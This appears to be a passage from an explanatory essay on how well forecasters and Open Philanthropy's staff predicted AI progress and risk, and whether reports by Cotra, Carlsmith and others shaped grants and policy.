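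| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The first row covers people who answered the survey, so it differs from the earlier table. The two groups' answers conditional on AGI and enough time were not very far apart.

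It is less clear how well the specialists represented their fields. About 42 per cent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The specialists also dropped out more often, at 51 per cent compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed were willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers. Some of them may have had more in common with Carlsmith than with a typical professor of machine learning, so the comparison didn't cleanly separate outsiders from insiders.

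Very low probabilities are also hard for anyone to estimate. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this on them.

### Who was right about AI?

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about what AI systems could do. The table gives the average probability that each group had put on what actually happened.

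| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' in each row, and multiplying the results, gives a rough measure of how strongly the outcomes favour the specialists:

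2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

That would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but a general improvement in language models would produce all of them. If they count as only one surprising result, the figure is closer to 3.

The specialists were also too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. These were presumably different specialists from the ones who forecast AI, but perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect rapid progress in it, and the AI specialists happened to be closer to the truth.

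Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. technicalities and colleagues had been 95 per cent confident that top forecasters do better than simple models. The institute points out that many of the questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events, which suits such rules.

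This is mildly encouraging for generalists, because much of their work is extending trends, which a careful person can do without a doctorate in the subject.

We can't tell from any of this whom to believe about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. It found an even wider gap in a later study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Either group could forecast benchmark scores very well and still be badly wrong about the risk of catastrophe.

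### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. By 2026, experts and superforecasters gave similar dates for AGI, defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median matches the one Cotra gave in 2020, though she was forecasting something different.

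The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. If so, a funder that had replaced its generalists with a poll of specialists would again have got a forecast that put progress too late.

The panel started with an embarrassing mistake over one question. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. That isn't the same as asking how likely each one is. Someone who felt sure that progress would be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it moderate, and would answer 75 per cent for slow. After criticism on the EA Forum, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, *Introducing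 LEAP*. titotal, who had criticised the AI 2027 model, wrote a full explanation of the error. The institute's staff specialise in designing forecasting questions, so outsiders helped them correct a mistake in their own field.

### Forecasts and reports

Tournament results are only indirect evidence about people like Cotra and Carlsmith. Unlike superforecasters, Open Philanthropy's researchers had no track record of accurate forecasting when they wrote their reports, and being interested in broad questions doesn't make someone a good forecaster.

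A report also has to explain its estimate, because a funder told only that the risk is 3 per cent can't tell which grants would reduce it. Carlsmith's premises at least show where to look, even if his probabilities are wrong. And a report may get the date right through errors that cancel out, or give a sensible probability to something that then doesn't happen. Each report makes only one or two large forecasts, so measuring their authors' accuracy would take a great many reports.

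Specialist knowledge can matter a lot without affecting a forecasting score. Benjamin Jones's review made Davidson's growth report easier to judge, but he gave no probability, so a forecasting tournament could not have scored his contribution. A better test would be to have a specialist and a generalist each write a report on the same question, then ask experts from every relevant field to look for mistakes without knowing who wrote which.

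### Forethought's doubts about itself

Some Forethought staff who described their work publicly in 2025 commented on expertise the team lacked. One thought that many of the team knew more about analytic philosophy, economic modelling and the effective altruist style of research than about machine learning, physics, cognitive science, history or practical policy work. Another hoped for applicants from law, political science, physics and machine learning, and worried that the culture might become too insular.

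MacAskill said the team lacked people immersed in the "empirical nitty-gritty", and that he wished he had more practice at it himself. His examples of people who were good at it included the AI 2027 group and their most thorough critics.

Staff were also concerned that they agreed too much. One of them described the six researchers' views as fairly correlated, and said that the group was "totally failing" to achieve its aim of getting the world to handle superintelligence sensibly. This matters because colleagues catch fewer of each other's mistakes when they share the same assumptions. If six people's estimates each have a typical error of 1, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is:

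√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/6)

The error falls to 0.41 with no correlation, but only to 0.91 with a correlation of 0.8, which is barely better than asking one person.

One researcher thought that much of Forethought's work deferred in part to a narrow set of views about AI, roughly those of Carlsmith and a few safety researchers. She worried that people could combine models from different sources without noticing that they themselves rejected some of the models' assumptions. A colleague agreed that most of the team held such views, but thought they had mostly reached them independently. He also pointed to the team's varied training. Staff disagreed about the risk of an AI takeover, pausing AI development and whether AI systems should have rights.

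They weren't sure how much more disagreement they wanted. One expected it to be frustrating and unproductive to employ people who see AI as a "normal technology", whose benefits and risks depend mainly on how society deploys it, though he liked the idea of inviting them for a week. Another had a shortlist of people he would be very excited to work with, including someone who didn't believe at all that AI would cause an intelligence explosion or explosive growth.

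## Whose decisions did the reports change?

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority before its staff had written any of the best-known reports. According to Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, the funder first looked briefly at the subject in 2015. The following May, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year.

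Four years before Cotra's draft came out, Karnofsky already thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably have worked on AI without this belief, but that the belief was important to prioritising it as highly as he planned. The belief rested partly on conversations. The three technical advisers he had talked to most, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He warned readers that they were all fairly junior researchers and not a representative sample.

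The later reports tested a belief that Open Philanthropy was already acting on. If Cotra had concluded that transformative AI was very unlikely this century, the funder might have cut its AI grants. Her conclusion was close to what her manager already thought, so we can't tell what he would have done if she had concluded the opposite.

Open Philanthropy also paid other people to study these questions. It recommended $188,558 for Epoch AI's own "worldview investigations" (*Epoch AI worldview investigations*) and separate general-support grants of about $2 million and $6.9 million. Open Philanthropy thus helped fund the Epoch figures that later revealed the largest error in its own report, Cotra's forecast.

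### The "Most Important Century" essays

Karnofsky made the most prominent public use of the reports in his "Most Important Century" essays. He argued that technologies that look achievable, such as copying a human mind onto a computer, could make the economy enormously more productive. He also argued that the economy can't keep growing at its current rate for much longer, and that AI could bring about a transformation this century. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he compares humanity's situation to being on a "rocket ship that took off five seconds ago".

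His colleagues' reports supplied much of the evidence about growth and AI timelines. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, for example, he explained past growth with the feedback loop that Roodman and Davidson had studied.

In November 2021 Karnofsky gave these probabilities for transformative AI, along with the range of other people's estimates he could sympathise with:

| Arrival by | Karnofsky | Estimates he could sympathise with |
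|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He has since said that he had already held broadly this view for several years. If he remembers correctly, the reports gave him better arguments for his timelines but didn't change them much. The essays may have had more effect on readers who hadn't thought about the subject before.

### Yudkowsky's charge

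Yudkowsky (2025) gave a much less flattering account in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed Open Philanthropy had let bad forecasts determine its funding and had promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His main examples were Cotra's median of about 30 years and Carlsmith's 5 per cent. He recalled staff telling him in person that grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, would depend on views like these.

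Yudkowsky invited people to prove him wrong. They would have to show that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, someone with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial funding, or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He wouldn't count allowing staff to disagree, or a public statement that AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, which he thought did harm. He compared the situation to a sinking ship where one passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, and then another in a much more expensive suit announces that expert analysis gives a 10 per cent chance of sinking as early as next week.

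titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* model, objected that neither AGI nor the catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can say which forecasts were bad. But we can still ask what the funder believed and whether its beliefs affected its grants. Most of the people who answered had worked with the funder, received its money or belonged to the same movement, and Yudkowsky's own institute had wanted its money. Dated documents are therefore worth more here than anyone's recollections.

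### Did staff believe the published numbers?

The longest replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* appeared on LessWrong. In one of them, a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that a 30-year median and a 10 per cent chance of "utter AI ruin" reasonably summarised the organisation's view around 2020, although the summary left out a lot of detail.

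Individuals often disagreed with the summary. MacAskill remembered that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Another commenter thought most people making Open Philanthropy's AI grants had considered an AI takeover more likely than Carlsmith did.

The best evidence on risk is a statement Karnofsky made in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that he had said he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate above 10 per cent that May. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky's statement was no help on a sinking ship. But Karnofsky ran the AI programme, so it is hard to argue that nobody with power over grants took a higher risk seriously.

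Davidson's 2023 report on how fast AI might take off implied earlier dates than Cotra's and came out two months after ChatGPT. According to someone who helped build the model, it already existed as a spreadsheet in December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results, and had a nearly final version well before ChatGPT. This account was a reply to the cynical suggestion that Open Philanthropy might have held the report back until such views became respectable.

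Yudkowsky had also blamed effective altruists at Oxford. Ord replied with records of an exercise he ran at FHI in 2017, in which eight people each drew their probability distribution for when AGI would arrive, without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was 17 years away at the time. This is good evidence against blaming Oxford as a whole, though FHI's staff didn't control Open Philanthropy's money. MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky had named as a typical Oxford effective altruist, said his own timelines had been wrong.

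One recollection partly supports Yudkowsky. A commenter described a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. If this is accurate, some insiders expected AI sooner than the published reports suggested. Yudkowsky would then be wrong about their beliefs, but he could fairly complain that the public didn't hear them.

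### Would earlier dates have changed the grants?

Karnofsky now thinks there is a better than even chance of transformative AI by about 2031. He accepts that his old timelines may count as bad, but denies that they led to bad grants. He argued that a trader can decide whether to buy or sell a share, and how to limit the risk, without carefully working out the probability of every future price. He said a 10 to 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 had seemed like plenty of reason to act urgently. Between 2016 and 2022, he spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

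Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had the impression that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the published estimates. Many staff gave those scenarios extra weight because they thought they could do more good in them.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a grant does ten times as much good if transformative AI arrives by 2036, because fewer other people will have prepared in time. One funder gives early arrival a 15 per cent chance, as Cotra's original report did, and another gives it 50 per cent:

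15 per cent: 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1 = 2.35, with 64 per cent of the value from early arrival

50 per cent: 0.50 × 10 + 0.50 × 1 = 5.5, with 91 per cent of the value from early arrival

Both funders should choose their grants mainly with early arrival in mind. But the second expects more than twice as much good from each grant, so it has reason to make many more. Earlier arrival dates might have changed how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI even if they didn't change what it funded.

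Karnofsky doesn't wish he had spent faster. He recalled people with short timelines urging him to treat the amount of money given away as a target, and said he wouldn't want more of that attitude even if AGI were a year away. He also thought many of them had wanted more alignment research and less policy work, which he considers a mistake.

Cotra's account of the technical safety grants before 2022 supports him on one point. If staff chose most of those grants by rules of thumb, her report can hardly have determined the choices. She mentioned the rules of thumb to criticise how the funder worked, which makes her account more convincing than a defence from someone who had been in charge.

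Coefficient Giving's recent behaviour is harder to reconcile with the idea that dates matter little. It says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is "planning for short timelines specifically". Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a grantmaking team explicitly connects its shortening timelines with its decision to put more effort into identifying missing projects and recruiting founders for them, because good applications hadn't arrived.

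If short timelines justify this now, they would presumably have justified some of it in 2020. But the researcher from the funded centre didn't recall many projects in 2020 that were ready to persuade the public of short timelines or high risk, so more urgency then might not have produced many more good grants of that kind.

### Did the reports crowd out better views?

The reports could have crowded out better forecasts only if someone was offering them. Karnofsky could think of very few people who had contradicted him with equally specific forecasts that now look more accurate, though he credited Kokotajlo with having been closer to the truth in one exchange. Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, but said at the time that the bet wasn't very serious. He described his reply to Cotra as saying that nobody knew the date but that hers was too late.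 That may turn out to be right, but it would have been hard to plan a budget around it without an alternative date.

Better forecasts also wouldn't guarantee better projects. A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, argues that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have funded a small team's attempt to build a self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky suspected a less direct effect, in which researchers learn what a funder believes and adjust their work to suit. He mentioned the superforecasters' low expectations of AI and the AI Worldviews Contest, where the prizes went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. Someone pointed out in reply that superforecasters in 2022 had expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025 in her report. Forecasters who wanted to please Open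 Philanthropy should have given much higher figures. Yudkowsky accepted that the superforecasters might simply have been bad at forecasting AI.

The researcher from the funded centre also remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the funder didn't want grantees to copy its beliefs. The researcher found this frustrating, but thought some communities had deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money.

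### Influence beyond the funder

Cotra's report, which had a median of 2050, clearly influenced another forecaster, Kokotajlo, who went on to lead *AI 2027*. On LessWrong, someone recalled a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for timelines of ten years and said that he stood on Cotra's shoulders. Kokotajlo confirmed that he sees his work that way. Another commenter thought he was giving Cotra too much credit, but Kokotajlo is better placed than most people to say what changed his mind.

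Influence on companies and governments is harder to find. 80,000 Hours concedes that macrostrategy is usually several steps away from anything a policymaker could use. It expects ideas to reach decision-makers gradually, through grantmakers and the founders of non-profits. But it says the field has a record of influence, and gives AI welfare as an example. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom did early work on whether AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration, and the subject is now on the agenda at Anthropic.

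The order of events makes influence plausible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic acted because of Shulman and Bostrom. Its staff could have come to the question through academic philosophy, for example, or their own conversations with language models. Stronger evidence would be a statement from someone involved in a specific decision about what had persuaded them. 80,000 Hours is also trying to interest people in this career, so it has a reason to look for successes.

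80,000 Hours gives a more specific example from the United Nations. After Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, the Secretary-General's office invited him to advise it. He contributed to a major UN report that called for AI regulation, new international institutions to govern existential risks and a laboratory to monitor long-term issues. This is better evidence of influence than a similarity between ideas. But 80,000 Hours says only that the proposals were "in keeping with" many of Ord's ideas, so other contributors may have wanted the same things. The report also only made recommendations, which governments could ignore.

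Similarly, Finland's foreign ministry published *Existential Risk Diplomacy and Governance* in 2017, a paper for diplomats produced with FHI and the Global Priorities Project, another Oxford group. The paper reported that the median expert in a 2014 survey gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. A commenter cited the paper to argue against Yudkowsky, because 2040 was less than 30 years away. FHI had helped to put AI timelines into a government publication, but the forecast came from the AI specialists surveyed, and publishing it doesn't mean that the ministry changed its policy.

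### Influence is not evidence of correctness

If officials act on half of all accurate reports and half of all inaccurate ones, the fact that they acted on a report is no evidence of its accuracy. If they act on 60 per cent of accurate reports and 40 per cent of inaccurate ones, learning that they acted on a report multiplies the odds that it is accurate by only 1.5. For forecasts of transformative AI, the factor may well be close to 1, because officials have to decide before they can see whether a forecast was right, and they usually know less about the subject than the forecasters.

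Whether a report spreads also depends on things unrelated to its accuracy, such as its title. The *AI 2027* team used a survey to help choose theirs. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", and he now thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Yudkowsky thought that putting the year in the title sacrificed long-term credibility for short-term gains. Another reader doubted that the alternatives would have attracted as much attention, which could be true even if Yudkowsky is right.

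An influential report can look better supported than it is. Ten people who adopt Cotra's framework may agree on a date only because they share its errors.

*The Population Bomb* is a warning because its forecast was wrong, yet it may still have shaped policy in several countries. Besides the American and Indian measures, 80,000 Hours lists China's one-child policy among the actions that followed Ehrlich's book. Here too, the order of events doesn't prove that the book caused each policy. But if it had even part of the influence that 80,000 Hours suggests, it affected far more lives than any of the AI reports is known to have affected.
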